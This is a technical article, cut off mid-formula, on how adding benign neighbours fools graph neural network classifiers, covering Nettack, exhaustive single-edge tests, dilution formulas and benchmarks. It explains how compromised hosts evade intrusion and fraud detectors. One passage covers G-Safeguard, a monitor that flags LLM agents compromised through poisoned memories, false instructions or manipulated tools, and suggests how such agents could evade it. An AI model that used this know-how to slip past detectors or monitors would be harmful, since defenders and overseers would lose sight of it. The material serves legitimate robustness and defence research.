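# Adversarial robustness of node-level graph classifiers to added benign neighbours

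## How node-level and graph-level classifiers use a node's neighbours

A graph is a set of items, called nodes, and the links between pairs of them, called edges. For example, bank accounts can be nodes, with the payments between them as edges. A graph neural network is a machine-learning model that computes a list of numbers, called a representation, for each node from the node's own data and the data of the nodes around it. A node-level classifier uses each representation to label that node, for example as "malicious" or "benign". A graph-level classifier gives one label to the whole graph.

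A node's neighbours are useful evidence of its label because linked nodes often share a label, a tendency known as homophily. But someone who controls a malicious node can often choose its links, and a classifier may label the node benign if it has enough benign neighbours. The number needed depends on how the model calculates the label.

### A graph with one compromised node

An example office network has five computers. C is the compromised node, a laptop that an attacker has taken over and wants the classifier to label benign. M is a second infected laptop, and B1, B2 and B3 are healthy machines. The edges are C–M, C–B1, B1–B2, B1–B3 and B2–B3.

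Each node also has features, the numbers that describe it. Real datasets have many features per node, but this example uses one, a traffic score from −1 (entirely ordinary) to +1 (entirely suspicious). C scores 0.8, M scores 0.6, and each healthy machine scores −0.8. The correct labels are malicious for C and M and benign for the rest. C's score alone clearly identifies it as malicious.

### Neighbourhood aggregation

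Graph neural networks work in rounds, called layers. In each layer every node's representation changes according to those of its neighbours. Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, showed that at least eight earlier models fit this scheme, which they called message passing. In the notation of Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?*, layer $k$ computes, for each node $v$,

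$$a_v^{(k)} = \text{AGGREGATE}^{(k)}\left(\{h_u^{(k-1)} : u \in N(v)\}\right), \qquad h_v^{(k)} = \text{COMBINE}^{(k)}\left(h_v^{(k-1)}, a_v^{(k)}\right).$$

Here $N(v)$ is the set of $v$'s neighbours, $h_v^{(k)}$ is $v$'s representation after $k$ layers, and $h_v^{(0)}$ is $v$'s features. The whole step is called neighbourhood aggregation.

The order in which a program happens to list the neighbours must not affect the result, so AGGREGATE is usually something plain. A sum adds up the neighbours' representations, and a mean divides that sum by the number of neighbours. Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues (2017), in *Graph Attention Networks*, replaced the equal shares of the mean with learned ones. Their model computes a score $e_{vu}$ from the representations of $v$ and its neighbour $u$, and converts the scores into weights that are positive and add up to one:

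$$\alpha_{vu} = \frac{\exp(e_{vu})}{\sum_{w \in N(v)} \exp(e_{vw})}.$$

The new representation is then the weighted sum of the neighbours, with $v$ itself counted among them.

The graph convolutional network, from Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, has fixed weights that depend only on how well connected the two nodes are:

$$h_v^{(k)} = \sigma\left(\sum_{u \in N(v) \cup \{v\}} \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_u d_v}}\, W^{(k)} h_u^{(k-1)}\right).$$

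The degree $d_u$ is the number of edges at $u$, plus one for an edge from $u$ to itself. $W^{(k)}$ is a learned matrix, and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function, such as one that sets negative numbers to zero.

The table below applies these rules to C for one layer, counting C among its own neighbours and leaving out $W$ and $\sigma$. A positive result means malicious. The attention row assumes that the trained model gives healthy machines less weight when classifying C, so their scores $e$ are 2 lower than those of C and M. The "new machine" has the same −0.8 as the other healthy machines, and its only edge is to C.

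| Aggregation | Original graph | With an edge from C to B2 | With an edge from C to a new machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.60 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| Mean | 0.20 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Graph convolutional network | 0.28 | 0.01 | −0.07 |
| Attention | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

One benign neighbour is enough to flip the label under either sum or mean aggregation. A new neighbour shifts a sum by its full value, however many neighbours the node already has. It shifts a mean over $n$ entries by the gap between the new value and the old mean, divided by $n+1$, so one edge moves a node with many neighbours less than a node with few. A single extreme value can still shift the mean without limit. Statisticians describe this weakness with the breakdown point, the smallest fraction of corrupted inputs that can move an average arbitrarily far.

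In the graph convolutional network, the result depends on which benign node the attacker picks. B2 already has other connections, so its weight is $1/\sqrt{4 \cdot 4} = 0.25$, and C is still narrowly classified as malicious. The new machine has degree 2 and gets a weight of 0.35. Xu and colleagues simplify this layer to a plain mean, which suits their purpose but leaves out this effect.

Attention avoids classifying C as benign in the example because of the assumption that training lowers the scores of benign neighbours. Their weights still never reach zero, and with thirteen benign neighbours in total, C would be classified as benign. If training had not lowered those scores, all the scores would be equal and attention would give the same numbers as the mean.

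The example is more realistic than it may look, even though it leaves out $W$ and $\sigma$. The survey *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (Bahi, 2026) describes a simplified model that removes the nonlinear steps and keeps only repeated averaging followed by one linear classifier. It matches the accuracy of the full graph convolutional network on standard benchmarks. Most of that accuracy seems to come from the averaging, which an added edge disturbs.

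COMBINE also affects how much added neighbours can change the result. The graph convolutional network blends a node's own features into the average, so benign neighbours dilute the node's features. GraphSAGE, another widely used model, instead places the node's previous representation and the neighbours' aggregate side by side. C's own 0.8 would then stay intact in the first layer however many edges were added, and the neighbours' influence would depend on how much weight the trained model gives to each half.

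### Why depth widens the receptive field

After one layer, C's representation depends on C, M and B1. B2 and B3 have no edge to C, but the first layer mixes their features into B1's representation, which the second layer passes to C. Each further layer extends the reach by one edge, so after $L$ layers a node's representation draws on the features of every node within $L$ edges, or hops. This set of nodes, called the node's receptive field, grows quickly with the number of hops. Bahi puts its size at roughly $\bar{d}^{\,k}$ for $k$ hops in a graph with average degree $\bar{d}$, or about a hundred nodes at two hops if machines have ten connections each.

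An attacker can therefore influence a target node without changing the node or its own edges. Adding an edge elsewhere in the receptive field changes the representations that later reach the target. In a graph convolutional network, adding an edge between a node at the boundary of the receptive field and one outside it also has an effect, because it changes the boundary node's degree, and the node's weight depends on its degree.

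Depth also changes which benign neighbour is more useful to an attacker. With two layers of plain averaging in the office network, C starts at 0.17. Adding an edge to B2 lowers C's score to −0.04 and flips its label, while adding an edge to the new machine lowers it only to 0.06, so C is still classified as malicious. The new machine's only neighbour is C, so the first layer raises the new machine's score from −0.8 to 0, and it no longer lowers C's score in the second layer as a benign neighbour would. B2 has other healthy neighbours, which keep its score at −0.4. The isolated new machine was the better choice against one layer of the graph convolutional network, but the well-connected B2 is better here. General claims about which nodes an attacker should prefer therefore need to be qualified by architecture.

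### From representations to labels

A node-level classifier stops at the last layer, $K$. It feeds each $h_v^{(K)}$ to a small classifier and reports one label per node. A graph-level classifier runs the same layers and then adds a readout, also called pooling, which combines all the node representations into one for the graph:

$$h_G = \text{READOUT}\left(\{h_v^{(K)} : v \in G\}\right).$$

The readout can be as simple as a sum or mean over all nodes, and a final classifier turns $h_G$ into a label. The classic use is in chemistry, where Gilmer and colleagues represented small organic molecules as graphs of atoms and predicted 13 properties of each whole molecule.

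The same added edge can affect node-level and graph-level models quite differently. With one layer of averaging, the edge from C to B2 lowers C's own score by 0.25. The average score over all five machines rises from −0.22 to −0.19, because the edge also carries C's suspicious traffic score into B2's representation. This does not make the graph-level model the better detector. Its average was already on the benign side before the edge was added, since three healthy machines outweigh two infected ones, and its single score could not have identified which laptop to disconnect. The effect on a graph-level model also depends heavily on its readout, because some readouts are much harder to manipulate than others.

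Some security systems label edges instead of nodes. *Defending Network Intrusion Detection Systems Based on Graph Neural Networks* (Galli, Venturi and colleagues, 2026) studies a detector of this type, in which nodes are hosts and each edge is a recorded flow of traffic that may be malicious or benign. Such edge classifiers join the representations of an edge's two endpoint nodes and classify the result. A change in a host's neighbourhood therefore alters the representation of every flow the host takes part in, so edge classifiers are exposed in the same way as node-level models.

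### What the attacker may change

Benign-node injection here means an attack that adds benign nodes to a compromised node's neighbourhood. Threat models, which define what the attacker controls, differ a good deal between papers.

Galli and colleagues assume an outsider who has taken over a host inside a company network. The outsider can add edges to the graph through that host's communications, but cannot directly edit the recorded features or the graph that the detector builds. They know little about the model and never see its predictions. In *EDoG*, a method for detecting maliciously added edges, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2022) instead assume that the attacker has full access to the model's architecture and parameters. This is the right assumption for testing a defence in the worst case, but the resulting success rate overstates what an outsider who controls one host could achieve. Tests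 of defences also differ in whether they use adaptive attacks, which are designed for the particular defence under test. Testing only against older, generic attacks gives little evidence that a defence works.

Both papers concentrate on adding edges. In *EDoG*, Xu and colleagues give the example of a citation network, where an author can add an edge by citing a paper but cannot remove an edge created by someone else's citation. They also found that adding edges succeeded more often than deleting them. In a computer network, deleting a suspicious edge may also mean giving up the activity that produced it, which the attacker wants to continue unnoticed.

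A new edge can lead to an existing node or to a newly created one. *JANUS* (2025), a paper on node injection, distinguishes graph modification, which leaves the set of nodes unchanged, from node injection, which adds attacker-controlled nodes and their edges. Benign-node injection includes adding edges to either existing or new nodes, as long as the compromised node gains neighbours that look benign. In a directed graph, messages may travel only one way along an edge, and an added edge that carries no messages towards the compromised node does not help it directly.

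An evasion attack changes the graph after training, when the model's parameters are fixed, whereas a poisoning attack changes the data from which the model learns. *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* (2026) describes poisoning as the more damaging of the two, but poisoning requires access to the training data, which the outsider on the company network does not have. In practice, the two can overlap, because if a detector's owner retrains it on recent traffic, edges added for evasion can end up in the new training set.

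Finally there is the budget, the number of edges or nodes that the attacker may change. Without one the problem is trivial, since an attacker who could link C to every healthy machine in a large company would nearly always win against an average. Bojchevski and Günnemann (2019), in *Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations*, give a definition that covers most cases. They divide the possible edges into fixed ones, which the attacker cannot alter, and fragile ones, which the attacker can include or leave out. If $E$ is the original set of edges and $\tilde{E}$ the altered one, a global budget $B$ requires

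$$|\tilde{E} \setminus E| + |E \setminus \tilde{E}| \le B,$$

that is, additions plus deletions must not exceed $B$. A local budget $b_v$ sets the same kind of limit for the edges that start at a single node $v$. An attacker who can only add edges is the special case in which all existing edges are fixed.

In the office network, an attacker who can only add edges at C, and only to existing machines, has two fragile edges, C–B2 and C–B3, and so four possible graphs. With a thousand candidate neighbours and a budget of exactly three edges, there are about 166 million. Attacks therefore search for good edges and seldom try every combination, so a failed search is weak evidence that no harmful set of edges exists. The attacks that *EDoG* covers have budgets ranging from a single edge, to as many edges as the target node already has, to 5% of all the edges in the graph.

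### Recall and false positive rate

Accuracy, the share of correct labels, is a poor measure when malicious nodes are rare. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 machines are infected. A model that calls every machine benign is 99.9% accurate and useless. Two other measures separate the errors. Recall is the share of malicious nodes that the model catches, and the false positive rate is the share of benign nodes that it wrongly flags:

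$$\text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN}, \qquad \text{false positive rate} = \frac{FP}{FP + TN}.$$

$TP$ counts malicious nodes labelled malicious, $FN$ malicious nodes labelled benign, $FP$ benign nodes labelled malicious, and $TN$ benign nodes labelled benign. A detector with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate would find nine of the ten infected machines and raise about a hundred false alarms.

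A successful evasion turns a true positive into a false negative, which lowers recall. A defence can always restore recall by flagging more nodes, or even all of them, so its recall under attack means little without its false positive rate. The attack can also cause false positives. In the one-layer averaging example, the edge that makes C look benign also moves B2 from −0.8 to −0.4. B2 is still classified as benign, but several such edges could get it flagged.

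### Fraud, intrusions and compromised agents

In fraud detection, the nodes are typically accounts or transactions. Bahi describes fraudsters who camouflage themselves by linking to legitimate accounts, so that averaging over neighbours weakens the evidence against them. Intrusion detectors look for infected machines or malicious traffic in graphs of network connections, where a compromised host can add edges by communicating with other machines.

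A newer use is finding compromised agents in systems of language models that work together by exchanging messages. In *G-Safeguard*, by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), each agent is a node, its features are numerical summaries of its past statements, and the messages between agents form the edges. After each round, a node-level classifier estimates the probability that each agent is under attack, and the system cuts the outgoing edges of those it flags. The researchers turned some agents into attackers with false instructions, poisoned memories or manipulated tools, and measured the share of all agents that behaved wrongly.

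Wang and colleagues trained the classifier on conversations among eight agents and applied it unchanged to groups of 20 to 80. In a group of 65, 51% of agents were misbehaving after three rounds without the defence and 12% with it; in a group of 80, the figures were 23% and 2%. Results were more mixed in other tests. When the attack went through tools and the agents ran on Claude 3.5 Haiku in a chain, the share rose from 21% to 29% with the defence in place. Wang and colleagues note that the method works from messages already sent, so some agents are already compromised by the time it identifies an attacker. The attackers in the main tests spread misinformation through chains, trees, stars and random graphs that the researchers had set in advance. A compromised agent that could choose its own neighbours would probably be harder to defend against.

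## One added edge on a citation network

The first measurements of how much a chosen neighbour can affect a node-level classifier come from citation networks, which are small, public and standard for testing these classifiers. Each node is a scientific paper and each edge is a citation. A paper's features record which words from a fixed vocabulary it contains, and the classifier predicts its research topic. The main connected part of Cora, the best-known example, has 2,485 papers on seven topics and 5,069 edges. The main connected part of Citeseer has 2,100 papers on six topics and 3,668 edges.

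The attack takes the same form as benign-node injection, although no paper is malicious. The target paper stands in for the compromised node, and papers on other topics stand in for benign machines. A malicious node in a detector has only one possible wrong label, while a Cora paper has six, so random new neighbours push the classifier's prediction for a Cora paper towards several wrong labels at once.

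### Nettack, the first targeted attack

By 2018 researchers knew that small, deliberate changes to an image could fool an image classifier, but they had not tested graph neural networks in the same way. Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, noted that neighbours might make a prediction more robust, because it depends on many nodes at once, or might spread the effect of a single false edge. To test this, they built Nettack, which tries to change the predicted label of one chosen node.

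Nettack first trains a simplified copy of a two-layer graph convolutional network, without the nonlinear step. The copy's scores for all nodes and labels are

$$\hat{A}^2 X W,$$

where $\hat{A}$ holds the network's fixed weights $1/\sqrt{d_u d_v}$ for linked nodes, $X$ holds the features and $W$ is a learned matrix. The entry $[\hat{A}^2]_{uv}$ is the total weight of $v$'s features in $u$'s scores. One new edge alters these weights in a simple way, so Nettack can calculate exactly how each permitted change would affect the copy. It makes the most damaging change and repeats the process until it has used up the budget.

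Damage here means a loss of classification margin, the score for the correct label minus the highest score for any other label. A negative margin means a wrong prediction. Nettack can add edges, delete edges or change the words in a paper, but only in ways that don't noticeably distort the graph's degree distribution.

Zügner and colleagues also separated direct from indirect attacks. A direct attack changes the target's own edges or features. An indirect attack, which they call an influencer attack, changes those of nearby nodes instead, in their tests five of the target's neighbours. In each trial they picked 40 correctly classified targets: the ten with the largest margins, the ten with the smallest and 20 at random. The number of changes allowed was the target's degree plus two. They then trained a standard graph convolutional network on the altered graph and counted the targets it still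 labelled correctly.

| Change to the graph | Cora-ML | Citeseer | Polblogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| Direct attack | 1% | 2% | 6% |
| Indirect attack | 67% | 62% | 86% |
| Random edges to nodes with other labels | 61% | 60% | 36% |

Cora-ML is a slightly larger relative of Cora, and Polblogs is a network of political blogs labelled liberal or conservative. Strictly, these are poisoning results, because the model was trained on the altered graph. Zügner and colleagues also tested evasion, in which the trained model stays fixed, and direct attacks still made it misclassify nearly every target.

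Indirect attacks are weaker than direct ones and need more information. Nettack's direct attack still did serious damage with access to only the 10% of the graph nearest the target, while its indirect attack needed about 75%. Someone who has taken over a machine can usually make it open new connections, and so can use a direct attack.

A budget of degree plus two is generous because it lets the attacker add more neighbours than the target already has. Nettack's results therefore showed that node-level classifiers are easy to fool, but not how few edges it takes.

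### Trying every edge

In *Understanding Structural Vulnerability in Graph Convolutional Networks*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2021) tested the effect of changing a single edge. They trained a two-layer graph convolutional network on Cora and another on Citeseer and kept the parameters fixed. For every node, they then tried adding each possible edge and deleting each existing one, one at a time, and checked whether the node's predicted label changed. On Cora, this meant about 6.2 million additions and 10,000 deletions. Because they tested every possible change, the results do not depend on how well an attack algorithm chooses edges.

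Adding one edge could flip the label of 79.57% of nodes on Cora and 84.66% on Citeseer. Deleting one edge could flip only 14.26% and 13.77%, respectively. The totals were the same when the attacker could choose between adding and deleting as when it could only add, so an addition could also flip every node that a deletion could.

Chen and colleagues also recorded each node's purity, the percentage of nodes within two hops with the same label. One of the flipped Cora papers had 12 edges and a purity of 100%, so high purity did not always prevent a flip.

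These percentages count a node as vulnerable if any one of roughly 2,480 possible new edges changes its label, even if none of the others do. They include nodes that the model had mislabelled before any edge was added, and they don't account for whether the new label might sometimes be correct.

### Why adding is stronger than deleting

Additions do more damage than deletions partly because the attacker has more of them to choose from. An average Cora paper has four edges to delete and about 2,480 to add, so the experiment compares the most harmful of four deletions with the most harmful of about 2,480 additions. Additions would show the larger effect even if a typical addition were no more harmful than a typical deletion.

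There is also a mathematical reason why adding an edge can flip a label when deleting one cannot. Suppose that a model averages the scores in a node's neighbourhood and labels the node malicious if the average is above a threshold. If every score is above the threshold, the average stays above it whichever neighbours are deleted, but an added neighbour can have a score below the threshold and pull the average down. *ATEX-CF* (2026), a paper on explaining the predictions of graph neural networks, makes the same point about a simplified network, where deleting edges only removes terms that support the current label but adding edges can introduce terms that count against it. Real neighbourhoods are seldom so uniform, so one well-chosen deletion can sometimes succeed.

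The damage from deleting edges is also limited. *GUARD* (2022), a paper on defending individual nodes, observes that an attacker who removes all of a node's edges at worst leaves a graph convolutional network to classify the node from its own features alone. For a compromised node, this would work against the attacker, because the node's own features are what look suspicious.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *What Does the Gradient Tell When Attacking the Graph Structure*, explain theoretically why attacks tend to add edges between nodes with different labels. Neighbourhood aggregation mixes the features of linked nodes, which does the most harm when the nodes are dissimilar. Liu and colleagues also argue that such edges make the attack easy to spot in a graph where most edges join similar nodes. A compromised machine that contacts ordinary machines would be harder to detect this way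 if its normal work already involves such contacts.

### The breakdown point of a mean

Chen and colleagues blamed the vulnerability on the mean itself, and used the breakdown point to make the argument precise. Let $f$ be an aggregation rule and $N$ a neighbourhood of $n$ values, including the node's own. Add a set $\tilde{N}$ of $k$ values chosen by the attacker. The breakdown point, the smallest share that can move the result without limit, is

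$$\epsilon(f, N) = \min_{k}\left\{\frac{k}{n+k} \;:\; \sup_{|\tilde{N}|=k} \left|f(N \cup \tilde{N}) - f(N)\right| = \infty \right\}.$$

For a weighted mean the calculation is short. With one added value $x$ of weight $w$, the result is

$$\sum_{u \in N} w_u h_u + w x.$$

The sum over the original neighbours is finite and the weight $w$ is positive in a graph convolutional network, so the result grows without limit as the one added value $x$ does. The breakdown point is therefore $1/(n+1)$. This is the lowest possible value, because the attacker has to add at least one neighbour. The median has the highest possible breakdown point, one half. The definition covers only additions, because deleting some values from a finite set leaves a finite result.

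This derivation is correct, but it suggests that well-connected nodes are more fragile, and experiments show the opposite. The breakdown point falls from 25% for a neighbourhood of three values to about 3% for one of thirty. The measure also cannot distinguish a mean from a plain sum, which has the same breakdown point of $1/(n+1)$.

The breakdown point assumes that an added neighbour can have an infinite value, but a paper's word features are all 0 or 1, and a computer's traffic statistics have practical limits too. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that no real node has an infinite value, and reply that a sufficiently different node is enough, citing their 80% success rate. That rate shows that harmful edges are common, but not that the breakdown point predicts which nodes they can flip. Predicting that requires knowing how far a node is from the decision boundary and how far a realistic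 neighbour can move it.

### Counting the benign neighbours

Suppose that a model averages suspicion scores between 0 and 1 and raises an alarm when the average is above a threshold $t$. A compromised node's neighbourhood has $n$ values, including its own, with mean $m$ above the threshold. The attacker adds $k$ benign neighbours, each with a score $b$ below it. The new average is

$$\frac{nm + kb}{n+k},$$

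and it falls below $t$ when $nm + kb < nt + kt$, or

$$k > \frac{n(m-t)}{t-b}.$$

The numerator is the total by which the original values exceed the threshold, and each benign neighbour cancels $t-b$ of it.

Take $m = 0.8$, $t = 0.5$ and $b = 0.1$. With $n = 3$, the right-hand side is 2.25, so three benign neighbours are enough, and they bring the average down to 0.45. With $n = 30$, the right-hand side is 22.5, so the attacker needs 23. Even if the new neighbours had the lowest possible score of 0, the attacker would need two for $n = 3$ and 19 for $n = 30$.

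In both cases the benign neighbours must make up more than $(m-t)/(m-b)$ of the final neighbourhood, which is about 43% here. With bounded scores, the attacker therefore needs a fixed share of the neighbourhood, so the number of edges needed grows in proportion to the neighbourhood's size. The breakdown point of 3% for $n=30$ is far below this share.

A single edge works only when

$$m - t < \frac{t-b}{n}.$$

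The left side is the node's margin. In the example, one added neighbour could flip the node only if this margin were below 0.13 for $n = 3$ or below about 0.013 for $n = 30$. No single neighbour could flip a node with a margin of 0.3 in either case, so the formula leaves open how one edge could flip four fifths of Cora.

Several features of the experiment help explain the result. Most Cora papers have few neighbours, so $n$ is small. The model applies learned weights to 1,433 word features rather than averaging one score per paper, and the attacker can search the whole graph for a paper whose words count heavily against the target's label. With seven topics, the attacker also only needs to raise the easiest rival topic above the correct one. The model's second layer also brings in the new neighbour's own neighbours.

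### The effect of degree

The formula also explains why a high degree seemed to give targets almost no protection against Nettack. After a direct attack, 0.3% of targets with one to five edges were still classified correctly, and only 5% of those with more than a hundred. An attacker needs more edges to cause a high-degree node to be misclassified, but the budget rose with degree too. It was the degree plus two, which is $n + 1$, and in the example the attacker needs only about $0.75n$ edges.

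Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, found a much stronger effect. They compared seven attacks under the same conditions in a study of about 453,000 training runs. Averaged over three leading attacks and four undefended models, the attacks flipped 88% of Cora nodes with one edge, 61% of those with five edges and 6% of those with 14. On Citeseer the rate fell from 84% at one edge to zero at 14. On Cora the rate rose again to 47% at 12 edges, but the results there varied so much between runs that the increase may mean little.

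The same pattern appears outside citation networks. *Can LLMs Fool Graph Learning?* (2026) tested attacks devised with language models and found that, in a graph of products, nodes with few neighbours were clearly easier to flip.

This affects how to interpret any average over a whole graph. *Mitigating the Structural Bias in Graph Adversarial Defenses* (2025) shows that most nodes in Cora and Citeseer have low degree, and that models classify these nodes less accurately even without an attack. The 80% figure therefore mostly reflects sparsely connected papers. Ngo and colleagues argue that real networks often have much higher average degrees, and that the usual tests exaggerate how fragile the models are.

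That is fair if adding each edge takes the attacker some effort. An author cannot easily add 23 irrelevant citations to a paper, but a computer can open 23 ordinary connections in seconds. High degree protects a compromised machine's label from one false edge, but protects it much less from an attacker who can add many edges with little effort.

### Sums, degree weights and attention

Replacing the mean with a sum may or may not change how many benign neighbours it takes to flip the label, depending on where the model places zero. If the model measures scores from the threshold, each original value in the example contributes 0.3 and each benign neighbour −0.4, so the total turns negative after exactly as many additions as before. If the model instead adds up the raw scores of 0.8 and 0.1 and compares the total with a fixed limit, each benign neighbour raises the total, so adding more of them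 can never flip the label. Training determines which case a real model is closer to.

In a graph convolutional network, the new neighbour's degree matters too. Fang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Noise of Structural Perturbations on Graph Adversarial Attacks*, analysed a one-layer network in which each node's features simply state its label and all of the original neighbours share the target's label. It follows from their equations that $k$ new neighbours with a single different label flip the target when

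$$k > n\sqrt{\frac{d_{\text{new}}}{d_{\text{old}}}},$$

where $d_{\text{new}}$ and $d_{\text{old}}$ are the degrees of the new and original neighbours, as the network counts them after the attack. If $n = 5$ and $d_{\text{old}} = 5$, it takes four new neighbours of degree 3 but 11 of degree 20.

Fang and colleagues report that the neighbours chosen by one of their attacks on Cora had an average degree of 1.66, against 4.08 for the graph as a whole. This is weaker support than it looks, because the attack first shortlists nodes using a score that divides by the square root of the degree, so it was bound to favour low-degree nodes. The attack did succeed more often than Nettack against the graph convolutional network, which at least shows that poorly connected neighbours are good choices. *Structack* (2021) provides more independent evidence. It grouped nodes by degree and, for each pair of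 groups, added edges between random nodes of the two. Accuracy fell most when the edges joined low-degree nodes. That experiment added 5% more edges to the graph and retrained the model, so it measures the overall loss of accuracy rather than the flipping of one target.

Attention changes the count by changing the weights. If each new neighbour has $r$ times the weight of an original one, the condition becomes

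$$k > \frac{n(m-t)}{r(t-b)}.$$

If the scores $e$ are 2 lower for benign neighbours, as in the office network, $r$ is about 0.135. The attacker then needs 17 benign neighbours instead of 3 when $n=3$, and 167 instead of 23 when $n=30$. But a trained model won't necessarily give the attacker's neighbours low weights, and if $r$ is above one, attention makes the attack easier.

Fang and colleagues tested attacks with a budget equal to the target's degree. Their strongest attack fooled a graph convolutional network on 97% of Cora targets and a graph attention network on 66%. They designed the attack on the convolutional network and transferred it to the attention network, so the 66% figure understates what an attack aimed at the attention weights could do.

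A fixed rule for the weights can do better than learned attention in such tests. In the benchmark by Ngo and colleagues, GNNGuard, a defence that gives little or no weight to edges between dissimilar nodes, cut Nettack's success rate with one change on Cora from 30% to 7%. They did not test attacks designed to get around the rule. On Chameleon, a graph of Wikipedia pages whose links often join pages with different labels, GNNGuard removed every edge. The attacks then never succeeded, but the classifier was no longer using the graph.

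### What a second layer adds

In the office network, a second layer made a well-connected benign neighbour more useful than an isolated one. For example, take the compromised node with $n=3$ again, but suppose its two original neighbours have only malicious contacts, all with scores of 0.8. Under one layer of plain averaging, three benign neighbours flipped its label. Under two layers, two are enough if each has nine benign contacts of its own, but it takes eight if they have no other contacts.

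After the first layer, a benign node with no other contacts rises from 0.1 to 0.45, just below the threshold, while one with nine benign contacts is at 0.16. In a graph convolutional network, the degree weights reduce the advantage of having more benign contacts.

The wider receptive field also makes indirect attacks possible, but they can only alter values already in the target's average, and the effect of each alteration on that average is divided by $n$. In the example with $n=30$, an attacker would have to bring 13 neighbours down from 0.8 to 0.1, and each would take many edges.

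Chen and colleagues measured the gap between direct and indirect attacks by running Nettack with budgets from one to five. They combined the accuracies into a score out of 15 that gives larger budgets more weight. An ordinary graph convolutional network on Cora scored 2.05 under direct attack and 9.50 under indirect attack.

GraphSAGE keeps a node's previous representation separate from the aggregate of its neighbours, which might make it harder to fool. On three citation networks, Ngo and colleagues found it the most robust of four undefended models. Nettack flipped 45% of its targets on average over budgets from one to five, compared with 49% for the next most robust, a model called GIN. But on a larger network of 169,343 computer science papers, the strongest attack flipped 71% of GraphSAGE's targets with five changes and 59% of the graph convolutional network's. These comparisons don't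 show whether sums are safer than means, because the researchers let each of these models use a sum, a mean or a maximum, whichever worked best on clean data.

### The worst edge and an ordinary edge

In the exhaustive experiment, the attacker always finds the worst possible edge. Ngo and colleagues tested a weaker attacker, who has the training data and labels but must plan the attack on a substitute model. With one change, Nettack flipped 30% of its Cora targets on a tuned graph convolutional network, and the best attack flipped 32%. On Citeseer, the best result was 35%.

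These numbers are consistent with the 80% that Chen and colleagues found. All the benchmark's targets were correctly classified before the attack, and a fifth of them were the best-connected nodes available. The attacker also had to predict which edge would work on a model they could not inspect. So a harmful edge exists for most nodes, but an attacker with realistic knowledge will often miss it.

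An edge chosen almost at random has less effect. A simple baseline in the benchmark randomly adds or deletes an edge. To add one, it samples nodes at random and links the target to the best connected of them. One such change flipped 13% of the Cora targets. This is only a rough estimate for a random benign neighbour, because about half of the changes are deletions and the additions favour well-connected nodes.

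Nettack's random comparison is closer to benign-node injection, since it only adds edges, and only to nodes with a different label. With a budget of degree plus two, it left 61% of targets correctly classified on Cora-ML, where the deliberate attack left 1%, and 36% on Polblogs. The dilution formula would predict this gap between the datasets. Polblogs has two labels, so the random neighbours all share the same wrong label, and with this budget they outnumber the original neighbours. On Cora-ML they are spread across several topics. Polblogs also has no word features to counteract the new edges, which probably accounts for some of the difference.

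The benchmark also shows that testing with only one attack can make a vulnerable model look almost immune. On Squirrel, another graph of Wikipedia pages, one change chosen by Nettack flipped 2% of a graph convolutional network's targets, while one change chosen by a different attack, PR-BCD, flipped 70%.

Margins depend on training as well as on the graph. Ngo and colleagues compared properly tuned models with models on fixed settings and found that attack success rates differed by five percentage points on average and by up to 19. Two detectors with the same architecture and data can therefore differ in how many benign neighbours it takes to fool them.

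For a detector with two labels, the Polblogs result may matter more than the exhaustive search. An outsider on a company network is unlikely to find the single worst edge, which requires knowing the model and every other machine's features, but could add many ordinary benign neighbours without that knowledge.

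## When an added edge really changes a node's class

Researchers first defined adversarial examples for images, as small changes that alter a model's prediction but not the correct answer. People can see that the correct answer is the same, because a photograph of a dog with a little added noise still shows a dog. A graph of thousands of nodes is too large to check by eye, and most attack studies assume that changing a few edges does not change any node's correct label.

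The assumption that added edges leave a node's true class unchanged is doubtful for a node with few neighbours. Suppose a paper cites two works on databases and someone adds four citations to works on robotics. A reader who could see only the citations would reasonably call it a robotics paper, and it would be reasonable for a classifier to do the same. *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (Gosch, Sturm and colleagues, 2023) measured how often this happens.

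They compare the classifier under test, $f$, with a reference classifier $g$ that returns the label the evidence best supports. Let $G$ be the original graph and $\tilde{G}$ the altered one, and suppose that $f$ and $g$ agree about node $v$ in $G$. Then $\tilde{G}$ is

$$\text{adversarial if}\quad g(\tilde{G})_v = g(G)_v \ \text{ and } \ f(\tilde{G})_v \neq f(G)_v,$$

$$\text{over-robust if}\quad g(\tilde{G})_v \neq g(G)_v \ \text{ and } \ f(\tilde{G})_v = f(G)_v.$$

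A classifier is therefore over-robust when it keeps a label after the evidence for that label has gone. Ordinary robustness tests can miss this. A model that labels every node benign gets a perfect score because no change to the graph can alter its output, but it is over-robust wherever a change alters the label given by $g$.

### The contextual stochastic block model

No real dataset comes with a reference classifier. Gosch and colleagues therefore generated graphs from a known rule, the contextual stochastic block model, which builds a graph one node at a time:

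1. Flip a fair coin to choose the node's class.
2. Draw its features at random from a bell curve centred on $\mu$ for one class and on $-\mu$ for the other, with spread $\sigma$.
3. For each node already in the graph, add an edge with probability $p$ if the two classes match and with a smaller probability $q$ if they differ.

They used 1,000 nodes with 21 features each, and set $p$ to 0.63% and $q$ to 0.15%. A node then has an average of 3.2 neighbours of its own class and 0.7 of the other, almost exactly as in Cora. They varied $K$, the distance between the two class centres in units of $\sigma$. At $K = 0.1$ the features are nearly useless, and at $K = 5$ they identify the class almost perfectly. To test a model, they added one new node to a finished graph by the same three steps, and repeated this 1,000 times for each of ten graphs at every $K$.

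Because the rule is known, so is the best possible classifier. It picks the class with the higher probability given the features, the edges and the labels of the existing nodes, and no other classifier has a lower expected error. Statisticians call it the Bayes classifier. The coin is fair and the model draws each edge independently, so the evidence adds up. If the two classes are equally large, the log odds in favour of a class are

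$$F + (s - o)\,\log\frac{p(1-q)}{q(1-p)},$$

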